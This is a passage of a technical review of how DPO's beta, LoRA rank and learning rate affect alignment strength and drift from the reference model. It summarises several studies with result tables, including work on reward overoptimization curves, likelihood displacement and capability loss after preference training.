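Safety training made all four models much safer, and its effect was slightly larger at β = 0.05. At both betas, 84% of the safety gain remained on average after helpfulness training, measured against models trained only for helpfulness. Plaut describes the results at ranks 16 and 64 as roughly the same.

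Alpha was 32 at both ranks, so the adapter scale fell from 2 at rank 16 to 0.5 at rank 64. By the first-step calculation, the two adapters should still have started learning at the same pace, which means a difference in initial speed probably doesn't confound the comparison much. Their similar results suggest that rank 16 had enough capacity for this task.

The small effect of beta is harder to explain. The learning rate was 5e-5, ten times the rate in the handbook's QLoRA recipe. Plaut trained on only half of the tasks, so most training stages made roughly 600 to 850 updates. These runs probably belong in the large-update column, where halving beta should roughly double the margin. But Plaut generally ran the agents at temperature 0, so they always chose the most probable next token. Once asking for the missing dose is the most probable response, another 10 nats in its favour doesn't change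 the output that the judge sees. The training pairs also differed by at least 2 points on the 3-point scale, so the preferred behaviour was probably easy to identify. Alignment strength could have levelled off while drift continued, but safety scores alone can't confirm this.

Two other results show that beta alone determines little. Helpfulness training after safety training changed behaviour far less than the safety training had, although both stages used the same beta and each used its own starting model as the reference. The data and the starting point must therefore also affect how far the model moves. Across all the training plans and both betas, changes in safety and helpfulness fell close to a single line, and gains in one came with losses in the other (R² = 0.77). The looser beta did not produce a better trade-off.

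Plaut tested only a twofold range of beta and kept the learning rate fixed. Full-parameter runs needed more memory than was available. Plaut cites Thinking Machines Lab's finding that high-rank LoRA can match full training, but the lab did not test DPO.

### What happens at much lower betas

Liu and colleagues varied beta over a wider range. They trained the Zephyr SFT model and the 7B Tülu 2 SFT model on UltraFeedback, and measured the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge. They do not say whether they updated all the weights, but they probably did, because they followed the Zephyr recipe, mention no adapters, and had eight GPUs with about 320 gigabytes of memory in total. Full-parameter DPO needs 130 gigabytes, not counting activations.

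The ranking columns, both for the Zephyr model, show how often the preferred answer in a held-out pair has the higher implicit reward and how often it has the higher probability under the policy.

| β | Win rate, Zephyr | Win rate, Tülu 2 | Correct by reward | Correct by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 7.57 | 8.50 | | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 74.4% | 51.3% |
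| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 74.6% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 75.1% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | broke down | 76.6% | 70.4% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the best beta is well below the 0.1 used in the Zephyr and Tülu 2 recipes, and that lowering it slightly past the best value can ruin the model. The evidence for the second conclusion is stronger. With 804 test prompts, a win rate of 14% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and each setting seems to have had one run, so the Zephyr model's 2-point gain from lowering beta could be partly noise. Lower beta also helped Tülu 2 and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, which both scored highest at 0.02.

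The table's last two columns separate alignment from drift better than the win rates do. As beta fell twentyfold, reward accuracy rose by less than 5 points, but accuracy by probability rose by 21. A policy reverses the reference's ranking of a pair only if its margin exceeds the gap between the two answers under the reference. In the example from the first section, the reference favoured the rejected answer by 10 nats, so a margin of 5 nats would make the implicit reward correct but leave the rejected answer more probable. At a low beta, the model learned much the same ranking by implicit reward, but moved far enough from the reference to reverse more of its rankings by probability.

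DPO changed the probabilities of a small share of tokens far more than the rest. Among common tokens, the one marking the end of an answer lost the most probability. That loss grew as beta fell, and answers became longer. At β = 0.01, the Zephyr model's answers averaged 359 tokens, compared with 205 before DPO. The KL penalty applies to whole answers, so a modest total change can include an extreme change to one token. Liu and colleagues suggest that this explains why models break down so suddenly at low betas.

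Their sweep may have varied training length as well as beta, because they selected each checkpoint by its validation loss, which depends on beta. In the original Zephyr log, with β = 0.1, the loss was lowest at step 400 of about 5,800. If the runs with lower betas reached their minimum later, their selected checkpoints had trained for longer, and part of the apparent effect of beta came from the extra updates.

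The choice of beta can reverse a comparison between methods. ORPO, which needs no reference model, scored 14.7 on this benchmark, higher than the published Zephyr model, which used β = 0.1 and scored 13.4, but lower than DPO at β = 0.01. A comparison of adapter and full-parameter DPO at a single beta could also reverse at a different beta.

### A different or stronger reference

Beta applies to the policy's distance from a reference model, so its best value depends on the reference chosen. Liu and colleagues kept the same policies but replaced the reference with a stronger model, either Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 or Llama 3 70B Instruct. The table shows the two combinations that helped.

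| β | Zephyr SFT model, Mistral Instruct as reference | Tülu 2 SFT model, Llama 3 70B as reference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.74 | 9.79 |
| 1 | 20.25 | 11.17 |
| 0.1 | 19.58 | 10.31 |
| 0.01 | 17.18 | 9.16 |
| 0.005 | 15.34 | 3.29 |

With Mistral Instruct as the reference, the best beta rose to 1, 50 to 100 times the best value with the SFT model as the reference. At β = 1, a pair loses most of its weight once the policy separates the two answers by about 2 nats more than the reference does. Training then mainly teaches the policy to reproduce the reference's ranking, which is useful if the reference is a better model. The Zephyr model scored 20.25, close to Mistral Instruct's own 20.55.

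A stronger reference didn't always help. Tülu 2 with Mistral Instruct as its reference never beat its own SFT score, and it broke down at β = 0.1 and below. Liu and colleagues think the two models must be similar, for example by sharing a base model, but they have no measure of similarity that predicts which combinations work.

Keeping the SFT model as the reference worked better than using no reference, so the reference is useful even at β = 0.01. When Liu and colleagues trained on the policy's log-probabilities alone, the Zephyr model's best win rate was 12.84, and its answers grew to 745 tokens.

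An adapter run can use an outside reference without losing its memory advantage if the software precomputes the reference's log-probabilities.

### How the best beta depends on the data

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *β-DPO* that the best beta depends on how much the two answers in a pair differ. They used Anthropic's HH dataset of about 170,000 conversations, in which the two answers are often similar in quality. For a second version, they kept the preferred answers and replaced the rejected ones with answers from a small SFT model, which made the difference in quality much larger. They trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters for one epoch on each version.

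Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33% on the similar pairs, but a higher beta helped on the pairs with a large difference. The saturation calculation may explain this benefit. A model can easily tell a good answer from a clearly poor one, so the margins on such pairs grow quickly, and a low beta lets training continue long after the model has learned the useful distinction.

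Wu and colleagues turned this into a rule that adjusts beta for every batch:

β_batch = β₀ · (1 + a · (M − M₀))

Here M is the batch's average reward margin, M₀ is a moving average over earlier batches, and a is a constant between 0 and 1. With β₀ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, a batch whose average margin is 0.4 above M₀ gets a beta of 0.12. They also filter out pairs with unusually high or low reward margins, which may be uninformative or mislabelled. They report improvements of more than 10% on models of several sizes.

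Because this beta changes from batch to batch, Adam doesn't cancel it, so the rule also changes how much each batch counts. A higher beta strengthens the gradient of any pair with a reward margin below 1.28, so early in training the rule gives extra influence to the batches where Wu and colleagues intend a higher beta to make updates more cautious. Any benefit at that stage must come from something else, perhaps the filtering or the greater weight on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

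### Beta crossed with learning rate

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough grid of beta and learning rate values. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and evaluated them on eleven benchmarks. The paper doesn't mention adapters, so the runs were presumably full-parameter.

At 4B parameters, the best and worst combinations of settings differed by about 295 Elo points on a chat rating, so the best model would win about 85% of direct comparisons with the worst. DPO gained 176 points over SFT, but the worst combinations scored below the SFT model.

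They ran the same nine combinations on two datasets, Dolci-Instruct-DPO from the Olmo 3 project and UltraFeedback. The table lists the best combination by average benchmark score. The third and fifth columns show the peak learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, which was 2,031 for Dolci and 469 for UltraFeedback.

| Model | Dolci: learning rate, β | Rate × updates | UltraFeedback: learning rate, β | Rate × updates |
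|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 0.0081 | 4e-6, 0.01 | 0.0019 |
| 1.7B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 0.0081 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.0019 |
| 4B | 2e-6, 0.01 | 0.0041 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.0019 |
| 8B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 0.0020 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.0019 |
| 14B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 0.0020 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.0019 |

For the 8B and 14B models, the best combination of beta and learning rate on each dataset was the worst of the nine on the other. Mahadik and colleagues attribute this to the preference data. But the UltraFeedback runs also made less than a quarter as many updates, and at these two sizes the best learning rate was higher by almost exactly enough to make up for it, so these larger models may have needed about the same total movement on both datasets. This evidence is only suggestive, because every best combination in the table lies on an edge of the grid in either beta or learning rate.

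Run length doesn't explain the difference in beta. The table of four combinations above is also hard to reconcile with the result on Dolci, where the worst setting for the 8B and 14B models combined the highest learning rate with the highest beta. If too much drift were the problem, the lowest beta should have done more damage. A high beta may remove from the gradient the pairs that the model has already learned, leaving mislabelled or unusual pairs to produce most of it. Adam would then scale up what remains. Each combination had only one training seed, so chance could also have affected the order of the results.

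Mahadik and colleagues also show that validation loss is a poor guide to choosing beta. The setting with the lowest loss scored 0.53 on average across all benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is the best final setting and 1 is the worst. One reason is that changing beta changes the loss even when the policy is identical, but comparing learning rates at a fixed beta was also unreliable. Partial runs were more useful, since the order of the settings after 30% of training correlated with the final order at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size.

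### The missing experiment

No published DPO experiment seems to vary beta, rank and learning rate together, though separate studies have varied each pair. Plaut varied beta and rank at one learning rate. Mahadik and colleagues varied beta and learning rate, apparently without adapters. Qu and colleagues varied rank and learning rate, but for SFT, which has no beta. They kept α/r at 2 and tested nine ranks from 2 to 512. On mathematics, the best Adam learning rate fell from 1e-3 to 7e-5 as rank increased, roughly in proportion to 1/√r. If a study varied beta and rank but kept α/r and the learning rate fixed, that learning rate would therefore suit some ranks better than others.

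Other studies changed one setting at a time. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports LoRA runs on the 8-billion-parameter Ministral model with 2,540 pairs, using β = 0.1 and rank 32 as defaults. Accuracy on its legal test was 70.1% with β lowered to 0.01, 71.0% with the rank lowered to 8, and 70.5% with the learning rate lowered to 5e-6. These three results are hard to tell apart, because the final model, trained with the defaults on a larger dataset, varied by about 0.6 points between seeds. Feng and Yang chose a learning rate at β = 0.2, then varied beta at that rate and found only modest differences. Oi and colleagues also varied beta and rank separately. None of these designs can show whether a low beta becomes harmful only at a high learning rate, or whether a higher rank changes the best beta.

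Running the full grid would be feasible. Mahadik and colleagues' nine UltraFeedback runs at 8B took 169 GPU-hours of training, or about 19 each. At that rate, 27 adapter runs covering three betas, three ranks and three learning rates would take about 500 GPU-hours, and nine full-parameter runs would add 170. Each run should record its margin in nats and the KL divergence on its own answers as well as benchmark scores.

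Such a grid would also test the small-update approximation. At a given rank, runs with the same product of beta, learning rate and α/r should have overlapping loss curves but margins inversely proportional to beta. If the curves separate early, the approximation is wrong for DPO. If they separate only at low ranks, the adapter's limited capacity is the more likely cause.

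## Does adapter DPO drift less for the same gain in alignment?

Nobody has tested this well enough to say whether adapter DPO drifts less for the same gain. Less drift seems likely because an adapter can change a model in fewer ways than full-parameter training can. Some adapter runs finish closer to their reference model, but many of those runs also learned less. The most direct evidence is Ferrara and colleagues' test on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, where LoRA matched or beat the reward-model score of a single full-parameter setting at a similar KL.

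### Comparing at equal drift

A finished run gives one value for alignment strength and one for drift, and both depend on when training stopped. Suppose a LoRA run ends with a win rate of 58% at a KL of 10 nats, and a full-parameter run ends with 63% at 25 nats. LoRA improved the model less but also moved it less, so these results don't show which method gains more for the same drift. That depends on the full-parameter run's win rate when its KL was 10 nats. If it was 60%, full-parameter training did better, and if it was 55%, LoRA did.

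A fair comparison needs a curve of win rate against KL for each method. We could train each method with several learning rates and betas, save checkpoints during training, and measure the KL and win rate of each checkpoint. We could then compare each method's best win rate at a given KL, or the lowest KL at which it reached a given win rate. Picking the best of many noisy checkpoints favours the method with more of them, so both should have the same number, and the selected checkpoints need a second evaluation on new prompts.

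Testing a range of learning rates has reversed a well-known result about SFT. Biderman and colleagues concluded in 2024 that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning and also forgets less. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces this result when each method uses only the learning rate at which it learns best. Across a range of rates, however, some full fine-tuning checkpoint always learned more than LoRA and forgot less. Lowering the rate was enough to make full fine-tuning forget less. This may not hold for DPO, but it shows that comparing two finished runs can mislead.

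In another SFT comparison, *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) plots 48 fine-tuning settings, with and without LoRA, by their KL per token from the starting model. Most fell between 0.02 and 0.3, and the helpfulness score collapsed above 0.3.

### Log-ratios on the dataset and KL on the model's own answers

Training logs can't be used to measure drift, because none of the metrics that Hugging Face lists for TRL's DPO trainer measures KL divergence on answers the policy generates.

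The log-ratios recorded on the dataset's answers can differ greatly from that KL. Suppose a prompt has only four possible answers, and two policies start from the same reference.

| | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the preferred answer | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Probability of the rejected answer | 1% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Probability of a third answer | 49% | 49.95% | 98% |
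| Probability of a fourth answer | 49% | 49.95% | 0.99% |
| Log-ratio, preferred (nats) | | −2.3 | 0 |
| Log-ratio, rejected (nats) | | −6.9 | −4.6 |
| Margin (nats) | | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| KL from the reference (nats) | | 0.017 | 0.64 |

The margins are equal, so the DPO loss is the same for both policies at any beta. Policy A still writes almost the same answers as the reference, even though it has moved further as measured by the log-ratios. Policy B now gives the third answer nearly every time, and its KL is 38 times as high as policy A's.

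*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) discusses a condition under which log-ratios do estimate one kind of drift. If SFT used the dataset's preferred answers, those answers resemble samples from the reference model, and their average log-ratio is roughly −KL(π_ref ‖ π). DPO's penalty uses the KL with the two models in the reverse order. Since KL can't be negative, the average log-ratio should fall as the policy moves away from the reference. The handbook's SFT models were trained on UltraChat rather than on UltraFeedback's preferred answers, so we can't interpret the falling log-probabilities on their model cards this way.

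One can estimate KL on the policy's own answers by sampling them on held-out prompts at temperature 1 and averaging their log-ratios.

KL per answer also depends on answer length. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a KL of 10 nats and a 400-token answer has a KL of 20. DPO often makes answers longer, so a comparison should report KL both per answer and per token.

### Where quality peaks as KL grows

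Rafailov and colleagues measured these curves for DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven betas for each loss and model size. Every run lasted one epoch, about 720 updates, at a learning rate of 5e-7. They also evaluated four checkpoints within the epoch. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset for 256 held-out prompts.

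As KL grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Runs with low betas usually peaked after only a quarter of the data, or about 180 updates, and then their win rate dropped as KL kept rising. There was no single KL at which quality began to fall. With the same settings, the 1B model reached much higher KLs and got worse almost immediately, while the 6.9B model was more robust, especially with IPO.

The curves fit a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), who studied the same problem in reinforcement learning in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model in place of human judges, trained a second to imitate it, and optimised against the imitation. The formula is

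score = d · (a − b · log d), with d = √KL

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks when log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero when log d = a/b. So if the score starts at zero, the entire gain is gone once KL reaches e² ≈ 7.4 times its value at the peak. Rafailov and colleagues found that this formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, though a quadratic in d fitted about as well. Each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points at 256 prompts, so the overall shape is more reliable than the position of any one peak.

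This shape is another reason not to compare finished runs, because two runs can have the same win rate on opposite sides of the peak. An adapter run that stops early may then seem to drift less for the same gain, even though an earlier checkpoint of the full-parameter run would have done just as well.

Rafailov and colleagues don't appear to have used adapters, and their learning rate is typical of full-parameter DPO. But they explain why the choice of trainable weights could matter. The DPO loss has many solutions because it constrains only differences between answers in the dataset. In their simplest example, there are three possible answers and two contradictory labels, one for the first answer over the second and one for the reverse. A policy that gives the first two answers a probability of 0.5 each minimises the loss, but so does one that gives almost all its probability to the third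 answer, which isn't in the dataset. Which solution training reaches depends on the starting point, the optimizer and the trainable weights. An adapter could therefore reach a different solution from full-parameter training at the same loss, with more or less drift.

Their results on length suggest a possible disadvantage of adapters. They found that an answer's length predicted its log-ratio better for smaller models, and for all models when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity relies more on simple features such as length. If this also applies when a low rank limits capacity, an adapter might stay close to the reference, but much of the change it does make could be toward longer answers. They didn't test this, but it could be tested by recording answer length alongside KL.

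### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The Zephyr logs show a fall in the preferred answer's probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study this effect in *Unintentional Unalignment* and call it likelihood displacement. The lost probability must go to other answers, and whether this does harm depends on which answers gain it.

The first experiments used a single prompt with one-token answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of that probability went to "Yes". A simplified example shows how this happens. A language model scores each token by multiplying a hidden vector by that token's output vector. Suppose the output vectors are single numbers on a scale of negation: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden value in the direction of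 the difference between their output values, 1 − 2 = −1. A step of that size changes the scores by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both.

This mechanism doesn't require training the output vectors. LoRA usually leaves them frozen but still changes the hidden vectors, so an adapter should be able to cause displacement too.

The main experiment was meant to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request in a set called SORRY-Bench. A judge model ranked refusals above compliance, and a reward model broke ties. Both answers were refusals in over 70% of cases, so most pairs trained the model to favor one refusal over another. DPO on these pairs reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Results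 on held-out prompts were similar.

Razin and colleagues then tried three remedies. The table shows the average change in the preferred answers' log-probability, in nats.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2B | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −48 | −59 | fell sharply |
| DPO with an added SFT loss | +29 | +20 | did not fall |
| DPO on answers from other models, labelled by people | +25 | +55 | did not fall |
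| DPO on the 5% of pairs whose answers differed most | −28 | −46 | rose more than with the SFT loss |

They chose the 5% by comparing the model's hidden vectors for the two answers, adjusting for length. After this filtering, the preferred answers still became less likely, but refusals increased. A falling log-probability is therefore a poor warning sign by itself. In Llama's harmful run, the log-probability of the preferred answers fell by 48 nats, less than in either of the handbook's Zephyr runs.

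Razin and colleagues don't seem to have used adapters either. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports displacement in Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with LoRA on the Reddit summaries. A modified loss reduced the fall in the preferred answers' probability but didn't stop it. Adapters therefore don't prevent displacement, though we don't know whether they make it milder. To find out, one could repeat the refusal experiment with adapters and with full-parameter training, then compare refusal rates at equal KL.

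### Adapter placement at equal capacity

In their study of adapter placement, Chen and colleagues measured drift for adapters of exactly equal size, but they did not include a full-parameter run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for one epoch on 10,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset, with β = 0.1, a learning rate of 1e-5 and adapters on the attention matrices. One adapter had rank 16 in the middle third of the layers. Another had the same number of parameters spread over every layer, at rank 5 or 6. A larger adapter had rank 16 in every layer.

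They measured KL on the tokens of the dataset's preferred answers rather than on text generated by the policy. The table shows averages over three seeds, with margins converted to nats.

| Model and placement | Trainable parameters | Held-out loss | Margin (nats) | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, middle third | 4.7 million | 0.663 | 0.92 | 0.0201 |
| Llama, spread over all layers | 4.7 million | 0.668 | 0.75 | 0.0204 |
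| Llama, rank 16 in all layers | 13.6 million | 0.655 | 1.51 | 0.0600 |
| Qwen, middle third | 3.2 million | 0.677 | 0.39 | 0.0063 |
| Qwen, spread over all layers | 3.2 million | 0.686 | 0.17 | 0.0025 |
| Qwen, rank 16 in all layers | 10.1 million | 0.674 | 0.48 | 0.0091 |

The first two Llama rows compare adapters at nearly equal drift. At almost the same KL, the middle adapter had a lower loss and a wider margin, so it did better on the training objective for the same drift. Yet both judge models preferred the spread-out adapter's answers, DeepSeek-v4-pro by 7.6 points and GPT-5.5 by 8.3, measured as the share of prompts won minus the share lost. So loss was the wrong measure of alignment strength for this pair, even at equal drift.

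KL at a given loss also depends on which layers the adapter changes, and training early layers seems to raise it. Chen and colleagues trained adapters of equal size on overlapping blocks of layers. On Llama, an adapter on the first 11 layers reached a loss of 0.670 and one on layers 14 to 24 reached 0.673, but the earlier block had nearly seven times the KL (0.0512 compared with 0.0076). On Qwen, blocks starting at layers 9 and 16 had losses of 0.680 and 0.681, and the earlier block had almost three times the KL. Full-parameter training changes the early layers, but so does a standard adapter on every layer, so these results don't establish an advantage for adapters in general.

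In an exploratory analysis with an earlier version of the code, Chen and colleagues measured drift inside the models. They ran 256 prompts before and after DPO and compared each layer's hidden vectors for the last token, defining drift as one minus their cosine similarity. On both models, drift rose around the middle layers and carried through to later ones. A layer without an adapter can therefore still drift, because its input has changed. This measure can't be converted into KL.

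When parts of a trained adapter were switched off, changes in loss again failed to match changes in judged quality. For the rank-16 adapter on all of Llama's layers, removing the middle third raised the loss by 0.016 but made no clear difference to the judged score. Removing the first third lowered that score by 0.45 on a 5-point scale, but its effect on the loss was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

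All these runs moved the models very little. Their largest average margin was 1.5 nats, compared with 66 in the handbook's QLoRA run, so the relation between drift and quality could differ in a longer run.

### Capability scores before and after DPO

Drift matters most when it damages something the model could do before. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent measurements of this damage in *CapTrack*. They trained seven Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with up to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data and compared their scores on 28 benchmarks before and after training. In a check with matched training conditions, DPO lowered scores by less than 3% on average, compared with 12.7% for supervised instruction tuning.

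Some losses were larger than that average. Knowledge scores hardly changed under DPO, but multilingual scores fell by up to about 9%. The largest Tülu 2 models similarly lost ability in languages other than English. Llama models also became 7% less likely to refuse unsafe requests. A comparison that relied on English knowledge tests would miss both the multilingual and the safety changes.

Thede and colleagues tested LoRA only with instruction tuning. At a fixed learning rate, higher ranks improved performance on legal tasks but increased forgetting. They conclude that LoRA "does not fundamentally change this trade-off". Their DPO results apparently come from full-parameter training, so the study can't show whether adapters reduce DPO's smaller losses.

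Adapter projects have also published scores from before and after DPO, but without a full-parameter run for comparison. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* gives results for the 8B model on six benchmarks, of which only Big-Bench fell. Besides the scores described earlier, LoRA DPO raised AGIEval, a set of exam questions, from 40.2 to 41.3 and IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 66.2 to 66.7. In Chen and colleagues' exploratory runs on Qwen, TruthfulQA accuracy was 31.0% before DPO and 31.5% after it with adapters on all layers, a difference that could be due to chance. These changes might be small because a low-rank update limits drift, or just because training was short and the learning rate was low.

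No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report a broad set of capability scores before and after DPO for both an adapter and a matched full-parameter run. This comparison is most lacking for multilingual ability and refusals. Full-parameter DPO has measurably damaged both, and nobody has checked whether an adapter with the same judged win rate would damage them less.
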